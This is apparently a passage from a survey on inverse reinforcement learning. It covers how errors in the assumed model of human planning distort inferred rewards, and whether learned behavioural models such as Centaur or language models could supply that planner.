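No planner will match a real person exactly, whether designers write it or a machine learns it. If small errors in the planner cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, designers can start with a rough model and improve it. But neither approach is safe if small errors can ruin the inference. Chan and colleagues found that inferring rewards with a wrong planner can be worse than not inferring them at all. However, their planner left out the person's bias entirely, and a slightly wrong planner might do much less harm.

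### When more evidence makes a machine more wrong

*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes a person who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work itself has a reward of −1, finishing brings a positive reward of unknown size, and finishing early is very slightly better than finishing late. A perfect planner would either do the work on the first day or never do it, but this person relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

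One algorithm assumed that the person planned optimally apart from random noise, and estimated both the noise and the reward. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to the conclusion that the person didn't care enough about the task to make the work worthwhile. Another algorithm, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned this a high probability.

A simplified version shows how the confidence builds up. Suppose the machine considers only two values for finishing, 2 units and 0.5, and assumes noisy rationality with β = 3. If finishing is worth 2, working tomorrow is almost as good as working today, so the person would relax on about half of the early days. If it is worth 0.5, working loses half a unit, so the person would relax 82% of the time. Each day of relaxing therefore favours the lower value by about 1.6 to 1, and six such days favour it by 19 to 1.

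When the person finally did the work, the first machine in Steinhardt and Evans's example treated all nine days as very noisy behaviour. Its estimate of how much the person cared therefore returned almost to where it had started, even though it had observed the procrastination from beginning to end.

More data of the same kind won't correct the error caused by a wrong planning model. As observations accumulate, a machine settles on the reward function that, combined with its planning model, best predicts the person's behaviour. No reward function predicts better than the true one if the planning model is right, but a false one may if the model is wrong.

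Long-term goals make it more likely that a model that is wrong about what someone wants will predict their behaviour better than one that is nearly right. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, could easily predict fewer. The first model would then look better until a shortcut to the goal appeared, when it would predict that the person would ignore the shortcut and carry on working.

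Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that understanding people's goals should improve predictions of their behaviour, since the way people work reveals what they are working towards. But they point out that a similar expectation had failed in language modelling, where models that ignored the tree structure of sentences predicted the next word better than models that used it.

### How a tiny error can have a large effect

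These examples show that a wrong planning model can mislead a machine, but not how wrong the model has to be. To study this, Hong and colleagues described the reward function with a set of numbers, θ. The machine chooses the values θ̃ that make the observed actions most probable under its assumed planner, and the error is the squared distance between θ̃ and the true values θ*.

They measured the error in the planner by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the person's actual probability of each action and q is the probability the planner predicts, the divergence is

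D(p, q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

The KL divergence is the extra log loss, on average, from predicting a person's choices with the planner's probabilities q instead of the person's actual probabilities p. For example, if a person picks tea 73% of the time and the planner predicts 50%, the divergence is 0.11. It would be 0 if the planner predicted 73%.

Their first main result, Theorem 2, is discouraging. It applies to any task with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed planner and any set of observations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the planner's predictions as we like, in every state and for every reward function, but for whom

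‖θ̃ − θ*‖² > ½ × the largest possible squared distance

The theorem also requires each observed action to be the person's single most probable one in that situation. If θ is one number between 0 and 1, the machine's estimate is wrong by more than 0.7.

Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. The person wants a high number when θ is near 1 and a low one when θ is near 0. A machine that assumes the person is noisily rational sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But when θ is below 0.001, this person is a billion times more drawn to numbers in a tiny interval around 1 than noisy rationality predicts, so picking 1 is strong evidence that θ is near 0.

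The quirk hardly affects the divergence because the interval can be as narrow as we like. If it is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices. The machine goes badly wrong only because its data happened to include one of those choices. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice, because it puts the person's bias exactly where the observations fall.

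### When the error stays in proportion

Theorem 3 gives a more hopeful result for typical observations. If the policies satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity, with a constant c, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The divergence is for the true reward function, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the upper bound on the squared error.

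Strong log-concavity means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters θ, the curve bends downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c. The curve can rise to a peak and then fall, but once it falls it can't rise again. In Hong and colleagues' example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla.

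When data are plentiful, the machine picks θ̃ over θ* only because θ̃ predicts better, by at most the divergence at θ*. The condition makes the curve bend enough that θ̃ must predict better than any point at a distance d by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² can't exceed the divergence, which gives the theorem's limit. Hong and colleagues assume the condition for both the person and the planner, but this argument needs it only for the planner, which designers can examine.

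Suppose someone has no preference between tea and coffee but picks tea 73% of the time out of habit. A machine that assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 infers that tea is worth 1 unit more, so its squared error is 1. If it allows differences between −3 and 3 units, c is about 0.045, and the limit is 2/0.045 × 0.11, or about 4.9, which is nearly five times the actual error. The limit gets looser as the allowed range widens, because a person with a strong preference almost always makes the same choice, so the curve is nearly flat there.

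The condition fails when an action is attractive for low and high values of θ but not for values in between. In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person stands in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and moving up is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10. A machine that sees the person move up has to choose between these two ranges, and a tiny error in its model of the person's planning could decide which one it picks.

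Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for two biases. For a person whose discount factor γ* differs from the assumed γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

The same paper proves a similar limit for people who are wrong about the effects of their actions. Both limits grow in proportion to the bias, but they can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the first limit is 500, while even a planner that gave all five actions the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 1.6.

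### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

The guarantees are so loose that the experiments are better evidence of what happens in ordinary cases. Hong and colleagues first used three 8-by-4 grids with walls, deadly lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point worth 1 unit. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The distant goal was worth 3 units, and the machine had to infer this value from the range 1 to 4.

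Some simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, which made them too willing to risk the route to the goal. Others were short-sighted and too willing to settle for the stopping point. The machine modelled them all as noisily rational, with neither bias. The divergence and the reward error grew with the bias, and small divergences always went with small reward errors. In one grid, underestimating the chance of a wrong move by the same amount caused a larger reward error than in the others, but also a larger divergence. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

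They found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander where the machine had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged the power of the engines, and others were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then collected flights from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. This time the researchers kept the imitated behaviour fixed and varied the machine's planner, from a near-optimal one to an exact copy of the imitation. As the planner became more like the people, the inferred pad position became more accurate. The researchers saw no sign that a small error in the planner could cause a large error in the inferred reward.

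This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The machine had to infer only one number, and a pilot's flight path is strong evidence of where the pad is. The planner also improved by mixing in more of the correct answer. Real improvements are likely to be less even. For example, researchers might model people's misjudgement of gravity correctly and still miss their slow reactions. Theorem 3 also shows only that a better planner lowers the limit on the error. The error itself could still rise at some steps, although Hong and colleagues conclude that the inferred reward will steadily improve.

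### What each standard planner tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked exactly which people's planning a machine can model wrongly and still infer a good enough reward function. The weaker of their two standards for "good enough" requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

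They examined three planners: optimality, noisy rationality and maximum causal entropy. The last assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably. The table shows which errors each planner tolerates when the machine has unlimited data.

| Assumed planner | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
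| Optimality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong α only |

Noisy rationality does fairly well by the weaker standard. A person's choices don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as they take the best action in each situation more often than any other. Many kinds of carelessness meet this condition, but a student who always starts a paper one month before the deadline, when two months would suit them better, does not.

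For all three planners, assuming a wrong discount factor or transition rule can make the inferred reward function fail even the weaker standard. This is worrying because, as Skalse and Abate point out, researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But in 2022 they required an exact match, so an inferred reward function could fail by being wrong about a single unimportant policy. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but left the question for later work.

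### Small errors in patience and physics

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that there is no such guarantee. They replaced the exact match with a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one removes differences that can't affect how policies rank, scales both reward functions to the same size, and halves the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs.

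For all three planners, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, may lead the machine to infer a reward function at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The only exception is a world where actions don't affect what happens next.

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.91 can stay at home, which is worth 0, or take a train trip, which is worth 10. A machine that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 could explain the person's choices by a reward of 10 for boarding and 0 for arriving one step later. It could also explain them by a reward of 9,010 for boarding and −10,000 for arriving, because the arrival then counts for −9,000 and the trip is still worth 10. But with the person's real discount factor, the arrival counts for −9,100, so the second explanation makes the trip worth −90 and implies that the person should stay at home.

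A better estimate of the discount factor doesn't remove the problem. If the machine assumes 0.9000 and the true value is 0.9001, rewards about a hundred times larger have the same effect.

If the machine kept using 0.90 in the same world, its mistake would cancel out, and it would correctly recommend the trip under either explanation. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone corrects the discount factor or the world changes. If a train got the passenger there immediately, for example, the trip would still be worth 10 under the first explanation, but −990 under the second. Researchers infer rewards largely to use them in new situations, so the cancellation in the original one is much less reassuring.

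Errors about the effects of actions cause a similar problem when rewards depend on what happens next. Suppose a move succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure gives an average of 0.8, and so does a reward of −199 for success and 800 for failure. If the move really succeeds 81% of the time, the first average becomes 0.81 and the second becomes −9.19.

Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the policy, which could come from a slightly wrong planner or too few observations. They proved that for any planner whose predictions change smoothly with the rewards, two reward functions can be almost completely opposed and still produce almost identical behaviour. For example, a noisily rational person with β = 1 picks cake over salad 50.25% of the time if cake is worth 0.01 more, and 49.75% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less, so an error of half a percentage point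 is enough to reverse the inferred preference.

### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Hong and colleagues were optimistic about inferring rewards, whereas Skalse and Abate described their own results as a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want. The theorems are compatible because the two groups measure different things under different assumptions.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the squared distance between reward functions. If salad is worth 0, a reward function that values cake at 1 is far from one that values it at 100 by this measure, although both rank cake above salad. Functions that value cake at 0.01 and −0.01 are very close, although they rank cake and salad in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that better measures existed and suggested using them in future work.

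But the alternative scales all reward functions to the same size, so it treats the reversal of a faint preference as seriously as the reversal of a strong one, even though serving salad to someone who likes cake 0.01 more does them almost no harm. The squared distance handles this case better, but only if β is known. Otherwise the person may not be nearly indifferent, because the same 50.25% could come from someone who cares a hundred times as much and chooses a hundred times more carelessly.

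Their assumptions about possible reward functions differ even more. Hong and colleagues assume that the observations would single out one set of reward parameters if the planner were right. Skalse and Abate reply that this is false in most real cases, and that strong log-concavity is an obscure condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. The condition excludes the train example. It requires every change in the parameters to bend the curve, but adding 9,000 to boarding and subtracting 10,000 from arriving leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the curve is flat for that change. A machine that considers every possible reward function can never satisfy the condition. Hong and colleagues' machine had to infer only the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so no such offsetting changes were possible.

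Theorem 3 is about the average case, while Skalse and Abate's results are about the worst case. By their definition, a planner fails if the machine would do badly for even one reward function, even if it would do well for nearly all the others. They acknowledge this, and suggest that a machine might do better if it considered only plausible reward functions, such as simple ones. Few people would value boarding a train at 9,010 units and arriving at −10,000, so a sensible prior would give that explanation very little weight. Nobody has shown how much such a prior would help with the complicated things people care about.

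Hong and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to narrow tasks, where designers already know the form of the reward and need to estimate only a few numbers. Skalse and Abate's warning matters more for an assistant that must work out someone's wishes from scratch and apply them in new situations.

### Misjudging how careful people are

Experiments in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, suggest that designers should choose β carefully, even though a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact. The experiments compared three kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons between two routes, and emergency stops, where the person decides when a robot should halt. People may find some of these much easier to give than others, so a single β for all of them is unlikely to be right.

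The researchers estimated β separately for each kind. In simulations on grids with coloured squares, they gave the simulated person four known reward functions and asked for five pieces of feedback on each. The machine then used the estimated β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people chose very carelessly, using the estimated β worked much better than setting β to 1, and almost as well as using the true β.

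Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone prefers tea by 1 unit but chooses so carelessly (β = 0.2) that they pick it only 55% of the time. In about a quarter of runs of ten choices, they will pick coffee six times or more. A machine that assumes β = 3 and sees six coffees and four teas will assign a 99.8% probability to their preferring coffee. With the correct β, it would assign only 60%, which leaves good reason to keep observing.

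Now suppose the person is careful and picks tea ten times, but the machine assumes β = 0.2. It will correctly infer that they prefer tea, but its 88% confidence will be too low. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

Skalse and Abate's result assumes unlimited data from someone who really is noisily rational. After a million choices, the careless tea drinker will almost certainly have picked tea more often, so the machine will rank tea first whatever β it assumes. With ten choices, β determines how much weight the machine gives an accidental choice.

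Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β also helped when people had systematic biases, both in simulations and in a study with real users. A low β makes the machine treat biased choices as weak evidence, so it makes fewer confident mistakes. But a low β doesn't indicate the direction of the bias. A machine that gave the student a very low β would stop inferring that they like to start late, but it wouldn't learn that they would rather start early.

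The estimate of β also affects which kind of feedback a machine should ask for. When people were very careless, comparisons gave it more information than demonstrations did, even if people were equally careless at both. Demonstrations became more useful as people became more careful. The main practical difficulty is that the researchers estimated β by asking people to pursue an assigned reward, and people may take more or less care over their own goals.

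### Misjudging what people could have done

A planning model can also be wrong about which options a person had. Steinhardt and Evans point out that if the model includes an action the person couldn't take, a machine using it may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid that action.

As Skalse and Abate report, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied mistakes about the set of options and showed that they can be catastrophic in some cases. To see how, suppose a canteen normally sells salad, pizza and chips, but salad has sold out. The machine doesn't know this. It considers two kinds of customer, both noisily rational with β = 1:

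| Customer | Salad | Pizza | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers lighter food | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Prefers greasier food | 0 | 2 | 3 |

A customer buys pizza when only pizza and chips are on sale. Someone who prefers lighter food would do this 88% of the time, and someone who prefers greasier food 27% of the time. An observer who knew the menu would be 77% confident that the customer prefers lighter food. The machine's model wrongly includes salad as an option the customer turned down, so it assigns a 69% probability to a preference for greasier food. If salad is missing all week and the customer buys pizza five times, that probability rises to 98%.

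The machine has the right formula for noisy rationality here and the right β. It fails because it compares the customer's choice with an option that wasn't there. Such mistakes are dangerous when some people would have wanted the missing option very much. If the machine's model wrongly included raw flour among the things the canteen sold, its conclusions would hardly change, because neither kind of customer would buy it.

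This problem also affects learned planners. A machine could learn perfectly how people choose among options and still misjudge what they want if it is wrong about which options they have.

### What this means for writing or learning a planner

Designers can reasonably write the model of human planning in advance when the reward has only a few unknown numbers, they know what options people have, and the machine will work in situations like those in which it observed people. They should also assume that people are fairly careless unless they have evidence otherwise. When these conditions don't hold, even a small error in the planning model may cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

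Learning the planner doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the theorems apply however the machine obtained its planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that learning may make planners more accurate but that no realistic planner will be free of error. That error is also hard to measure when the planner is learned. Theorem 3 bounds the reward error by how well the planner predicts behaviour when given the true rewards, but a machine that learns the planner and the rewards together can only check its predictions with the rewards it has inferred. Shah and colleagues' best-predicting planner did well on that check even though the inferred rewards were almost useless. To estimate how well a planner predicts behaviour from the true rewards, researchers need some tasks where they already know what people want.

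Fixing part of the planner's structure helps only if the remaining errors are harmless. Designers may gain more by restricting which reward functions they consider. Skalse and Abate note that this could remove the pairs of reward functions behind their negative results, but the designers must be sure they haven't excluded the true one. Skalse and Abate also recommend examining inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence, and building machines that act cautiously in case the rewards are wrong.

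Researchers could begin to settle the disagreement by repeating Hong and colleagues' grid experiment with a separate unknown reward for each of the 32 squares, instead of one unknown number. They would give the machine planning models of varying accuracy and a prior that favours simple reward functions, then move the walls and measure how much reward a simulated person loses by following the machine's advice. If the loss shrank steadily as the planning model improved, the worst cases would probably be rare enough for designers to rely on gradual improvement. If large losses remained common even with very accurate planning models, the danger described in Skalse and Abate's theorems would be common in practice.

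Researchers could then run the same test with paid participants. They should include planning models that are wrong in realistic ways, such as one that gets discounting right but leaves out false beliefs, because people's actual errors may be harmless or may be the kind that distort the inferred rewards most.

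## Whether models trained on large behavioural datasets can supply the planner

Shah and colleagues tried to learn a planner from simulated demonstrators in 2019. Psychologists have since recorded real people's choices on a much larger scale, and some neural networks trained on these records predict choices better than established theories do. If one of these networks has captured how people decide, designers could use it as the planner instead of writing one by hand or learning a new one for each person.

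### Learning from thousands of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Each participant's payment depended on one of their choices, picked at random. The experiment covered 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset.

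A neural network with no restrictions can learn almost any pattern in such choices, but it needs a lot of data and is hard to interpret. Peterson and colleagues therefore built networks that took part of their structure from psychology. In the version based on prospect theory, the value of a gamble is

V = Σ u(xᵢ) q(pᵢ)

where xᵢ is a payoff, pᵢ is its probability, u is how much a person cares about the payoff, and q is how much weight they give the probability. The networks learned the shapes of u and q from the data. As in noisy rationality, the chance of choosing a gamble rose exponentially with its value.

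A stricter version, based on expected utility theory, used the stated probabilities unchanged and learned only u. The least restrictive version could use any function of the two gambles, so the value of one could depend on the other. The table shows how often each model's predicted choice matched that of most participants.

| What the model could learn | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| The utility of payoffs (expected utility) | 81.41% |
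| Utilities and probability weights (prospect theory) | 82.33% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.81% |
| When to use which of several simple theories | 84.15% |

The restrictions greatly reduced how much data the networks needed. With a quarter of the data, the expected utility network could learn a utility function that predicted better than any researchers had proposed. The prospect theory network needed only a fifth of the data to learn a probability weighting function that improved on researchers' proposals in the same way. Theories written by people tended to predict better than machine-learning models on datasets as small as those in earlier studies, but the machine-learning models did better as the data grew. A designer with data on only a few hundred choices should therefore write more of the planner in advance than one with a dataset as large as this one.

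The last model in the table, which Peterson and colleagues called a mixture of theories, predicted about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data. It has two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight, and two probability weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the mix of these functions. When every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model doesn't use the functions and instead predicts a fixed chance that people will pick the worse gamble.

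This model predicts well but makes it harder to say what a person wants. Suppose a bet offers even odds of winning $30 or losing $20. If every dollar counts equally, the bet is worth 5. If losses count double, it is worth −5. If the model gives the first value a weight of 0.7 and the second a weight of 0.3, the bet is worth 2. With the weights swapped, it is worth −2. Because the weights depend on the other gamble on offer, a person can like the bet in one problem and dislike it in the next.

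A machine needs only the right weights to predict these choices, but to place bets on the person's behalf, it has to decide whether losing $20 really matters to them as much as winning $40, or whether some alternatives make them overreact to losses. We can't tell which from the payments, because they determine how many dollars people receive but not how much people care about each one.

The model also describes a group's choices better than any one person's. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted it to individual participants, its mean squared error on new choices was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. This reduction of about 8% is useful, but most of the error remains.

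The advantage of learned models extends beyond gambles to strategic games. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A deep neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

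### A language model trained on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover many kinds of task with one model. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text to make Psych-101, a dataset of about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The tasks include gambling, memory and multi-step planning. Each transcript gives a participant's instructions, then everything they saw, chose and earned.

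Binz and colleagues used these transcripts to train Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training penalised only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so Centaur didn't have to learn to write instructions. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They kept back 10% of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments outside the training data, including a familiar planning task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), a choice between three slot machines, and a set of logic problems. The table gives the average log loss, where lower is better.

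| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and one that gave it 57% would score 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models on new participants in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also predicted response times better, although its training included only choices.

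Some of these comparisons overstate Centaur's advantage. Guessing at random among three slot machines gives a log loss of about 1.10, so the specialised model in that test was barely better than chance. Binz and colleagues had fitted it to a task with two machines. For the familiar experiments, they gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) that this puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each person. Centaur can adapt to an individual using their earlier choices in the transcript.

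### Running Centaur without a person's record

Those earlier choices also make prediction easier than the planner's task, which is to produce a complete policy without a record of what the person has just done.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the two swap halfway through 100 rounds. Suppose a participant plays the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the other 45. A rule of repeating the last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulated player that follows this rule never switches machines.

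When Centaur played this game using only its own earlier choices, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched at all. Llama, which had predicted choices less accurately, adapted in a more lifelike way. The benchmark was a simple simulated learner, so this test doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

A second test did use human data, and its result conflicts with one from Binz and colleagues. In the horizon task, participants choose between two slot machines, four times as instructed and then either once or six times freely. People with six free choices left are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people (54.12 points on average, against 52.78) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. Namazova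 and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left, or people's improvement over the six free choices.

Binz and colleagues measured average earnings and a number summarising how much a player values information, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players chose the better machine at each stage. Two players can earn the same amount while exploring at different times, so the earnings don't contradict Namazova and colleagues' result. The claims about exploration are harder to reconcile, and doing so would require applying both measures to the same runs.

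The third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was outside Centaur's training data. Participants must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur and behaved more like people. Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones. This counts against using it as a general planner, although it did well on the unfamiliar tasks that Binz and colleagues chose.

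### Does Centaur respond to the goal?

A planner must also change its predictions when the person's goal changes. In a psychology experiment, the instructions usually state the goal. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested how much Centaur depends on the instructions, on the four tasks where it had predicted people best.

In one condition, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of what happened in each round. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks. When they removed everything except the sequence of answers, Centaur still did better in two of the four. Xie and Zhu had earlier raised a similar concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Liu and Ding report that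 Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still performed much better than the specialised models.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat an answer. The first two conditions are weaker evidence for this than they look. In one task, the record of each round shows how many points the participant got and how many the other answer would have earned, so a reader could work out the goal without instructions. And if a transcript shows someone ignoring an instruction to answer J, a good predictor should predict that they will keep ignoring it.

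The condition with only the answers is more troubling for value learning. Centaur had no information in that condition about what people could gain, so it can't have predicted them by connecting goals to actions. However, its predictions were significantly better with the original text in all four tasks, so it does use some of the information about the task. Liu and Ding also say that their results don't invalidate the general approach.

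Other critics dispute that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour is a sign that a model shares their mental processes. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

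*Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) imagines a demon that compares formal descriptions of the tasks Centaur performs. The demon would find that they are all the same task, finishing a story about a participant, with only the words of the story changed. The paper accepts that models like Centaur may keep getting better at this, but only for patterns of behaviour that are preserved when described in text.

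Binz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Their article says the next step for research is to turn Centaur into a unified theory of cognition, and *Not Even Wrong* notes that the article's claim is more cautious than their preprint's. They haven't settled the dispute about instructions. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings, but they had not responded when it published its story.

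For value learning, the objections about mental processes matter less than the objections about goals. A planner that works nothing like a brain could still be useful if its predictions changed correctly whenever the reward or the situation changed.

### Models that people can read

Some researchers use large datasets to find simpler models, which designers could inspect for mistakes before relying on them. Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained networks that keep only a few numbers in memory, often one to four, and update them after each choice and reward. Across six tasks and eight datasets from animals and people, these networks predicted individuals' behaviour better than classical models.

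One classical model, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, updates the value V of an option after a reward r:

V ← V + α (r − V)

The rule keeps the learning rate α constant. If α is 0.5, an option valued at 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a reward of 1, then to 0.875 after another. Ji-An and colleagues plotted how a tiny network's memory changed after each reward and found learning rates that depended on the network's current state. They did not have to think of that possibility and write a model of it first.

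A tiny network can also work with a realistic amount of data from each person. Ji-An and colleagues first trained a model on data from many participants, then used it to train a network for each individual, which needed only a few hundred of that person's choices. That is far less data than Shah and colleagues used, but the tasks were simpler and the network received every reward as an input, so it never had to infer what the participant wanted.

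Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a readable model in a different way. In the experiment they studied, people chose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to generate a possible strategy, in which people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This strategy predicted choices better than the three in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.

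The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy didn't. In these cases, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules brought the score to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The new model fits on one line, so a designer can see exactly which assumptions about people it contains.

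A readable model doesn't show which of its parts are preferences and which are mistakes. For example, someone who gives extra weight to the best expert may be taking a shortcut to save effort, or may dislike relying on experts they don't trust.

### Language models expect people to be too rational

Designers might skip the special training and ask an ordinary language model what a person's actions reveal about what they want. The model's training data includes many accounts of people explaining, regretting and excusing what they did, so it may have learned some of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people need in order to understand each other.

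In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five models the gambles from the dataset of Peterson and colleagues and asked what people would choose. When the models reasoned step by step, they strongly tended to predict that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value, meaning the higher average payout. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and people's choices was 0.61.

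More capable models generally followed the rule more closely, so greater capability alone didn't make them better at predicting human error. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were less rational but also less consistent, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities completely. GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

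In the other direction, the models had to infer preferences from choices. They compared 47 decisions in which someone chose a set of sweets, and judged which were stronger evidence that the person liked a particular one. For example, giving up two other sweets to get it is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.97, and at 0.87 in a version with electric shocks instead of sweets.

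GPT-4o therefore interpreted other people's choices much as humans do. But humans tend to assume that others choose rationally, and their rankings in the sweets task correlated at 0.98 with those of a rational model. Agreement with human judgement is some evidence that a language model has learned our shared assumptions about preferences, but it doesn't show that the inferences are correct, because nobody checked them against what a real person wanted. A machine that learned from people how to interpret behaviour might also learn to assume that a student who always starts late has good reasons for it.

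Liu and colleagues ran the tests of inference in April and May 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. Priyadarshini reported in the Digital Trends article *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* that a newer study found the same tendency in strategic situations. This second-hand account does not establish how strong the tendency is in the leading models of 2026. Extra training on human choices can probably reduce it, since that training made Centaur much better than Llama at predicting people. A designer who wants to use a current model would need to repeat the tests on it.

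### From predictions to preferences

All of these models learn a policy, which value learning must still divide into a reward function and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even when the entire policy is known, so data on ten million choices can't determine that division without some further assumption.

Laboratory tasks supply part of that assumption because the experimenter sets the payoffs. If participants earn money for each point and someone keeps playing a slot machine that pays 40 points on average when another pays 60, we can reasonably call it a mistake. We can't say the same of someone who keeps going to a restaurant their friends consider worse than the one next door, because we don't know what they want from a restaurant. A network trained on the points as well as the choices can learn how people respond to rewards, which is much of what a planner has to capture.

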